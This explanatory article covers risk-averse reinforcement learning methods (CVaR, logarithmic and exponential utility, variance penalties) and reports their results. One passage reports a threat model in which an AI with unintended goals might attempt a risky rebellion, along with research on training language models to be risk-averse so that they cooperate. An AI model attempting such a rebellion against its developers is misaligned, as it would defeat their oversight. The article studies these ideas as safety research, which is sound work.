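An agent that trains on CVaR usually learns from only the worst α share of its runs. With α = 5%, it discards 95 of every 100 runs, which makes learning slow. The discarded runs can also be the most informative ones. Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α is 20%. The average of the worst fifth stays at zero until the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, so improving from a 10% success rate to 20% doesn't raise its score.

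Exploration suffers when the training program discards the runs in which the agent has stumbled on a better strategy. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and proves that it can leave training stuck. *Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every run but limiting how much a good one can count. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also tries to make better use of the data.

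CVaR training has a clearer benefit for language models, which can already produce good answers before this training starts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares small models that an earlier method had trained on either the worst 10% or the worst 90% of their responses.

| Task | Trained on worst 10%: score on worst 20% | Trained on worst 10%: score on worst 80% | Trained on worst 90%: score on worst 20% | Trained on worst 90%: score on worst 80% |
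|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 9.14 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.086 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

For film reviews, the cautious model did much better on its worst responses and somewhat worse on the broader average, although these scores varied a lot between training runs. On the two safety tasks, the cautious model scored better on both measures. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. On film reviews, this model scored 0.67 on the worst 20% of responses and 0.90 on the worst 80%.

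### Betting with a logarithm

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested the logarithm in a betting game. An agent starts with 100 and decides in each round how much of its money to bet on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the bet, and tails takes away 40%. Betting everything gains 5% per round on average, but one head and one tail turn 100 into 90. Almost every agent that keeps betting everything is eventually ruined, while a few become very rich. Maximising the average logarithm of its money leads the agent to bet only a quarter of it each round.

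After 1,000 rounds, agents trained on ordinary rewards had a median of 0.00025, and those trained on the logarithm had a median of 5,645. In 100 test runs, the ordinary agents also had the lower mean, 115 compared with 15,883. But over a million runs, the ordinary agents' mean rose to about 48,010, because the larger sample included some of the rare runs that ended in a fortune. An average over 100 runs can be far above or below the true mean. For a principal who could pool the winnings of a million agents, the riskier policy trained on ordinary rewards might be the better choice.

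Some of the agents trained on the logarithm got stuck betting nothing. They missed a favourable bet but still did much better than the typical ordinary agent.

### Good gambles refused

The same objective can be sensible for small stakes and extremely cautious for large ones. With β = −0.01 per dollar, a coin flip between nothing and $100 is worth about $38 to the agent. A coin flip between nothing and a prize of any size is worth at most about $69, so the agent would choose a certain $70 over an even chance of $1 billion.

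Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to be risk-averse, because a system with goals its developers didn't intend might then accept a small, certain payment for cooperating instead of attempting a risky rebellion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that around 10 cents per day could be enough. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models toward a risk-averse objective with β = −0.01. They gave a copy of each model a written description of a cautious character and trained the original to respond as the copy would.

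When the question format changed, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on examples in the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. For the two Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that offered a gamble only just worth taking. After the training, all four models also showed an unintended increase in their preference for immediate rewards.

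Penalising variance can make an agent refuse a gamble that never does worse than the safe option. Suppose one policy earns 50 with a 90% chance and 150 otherwise, and the alternative is a certain 50. With λ = 0.05, the gamble's mean minus the variance penalty is only 15, so the agent prefers the certain 50. The exponential objective with β = −0.1 values the gamble at 51, so an agent maximising it would take the gamble.

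*Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with variation over time. An existing measure compares the reward at each step with the average over all steps, so if an agent is certain to earn 0 and then 10, the difference counts as risk. An agent selling a large block of shares may expect bigger losses at the start, and if trained on this measure, it would distort its trading to even them out. Cacciamani and colleagues instead compare each reward with the expected reward for that step, which removes the penalty for patterns known in advance. They also give a version that penalises large windfalls less, so that adding a possible gain never lowers a policy's value. In the example with the occasional 150, that version values the policy at 50.6, and the agent accepts it.
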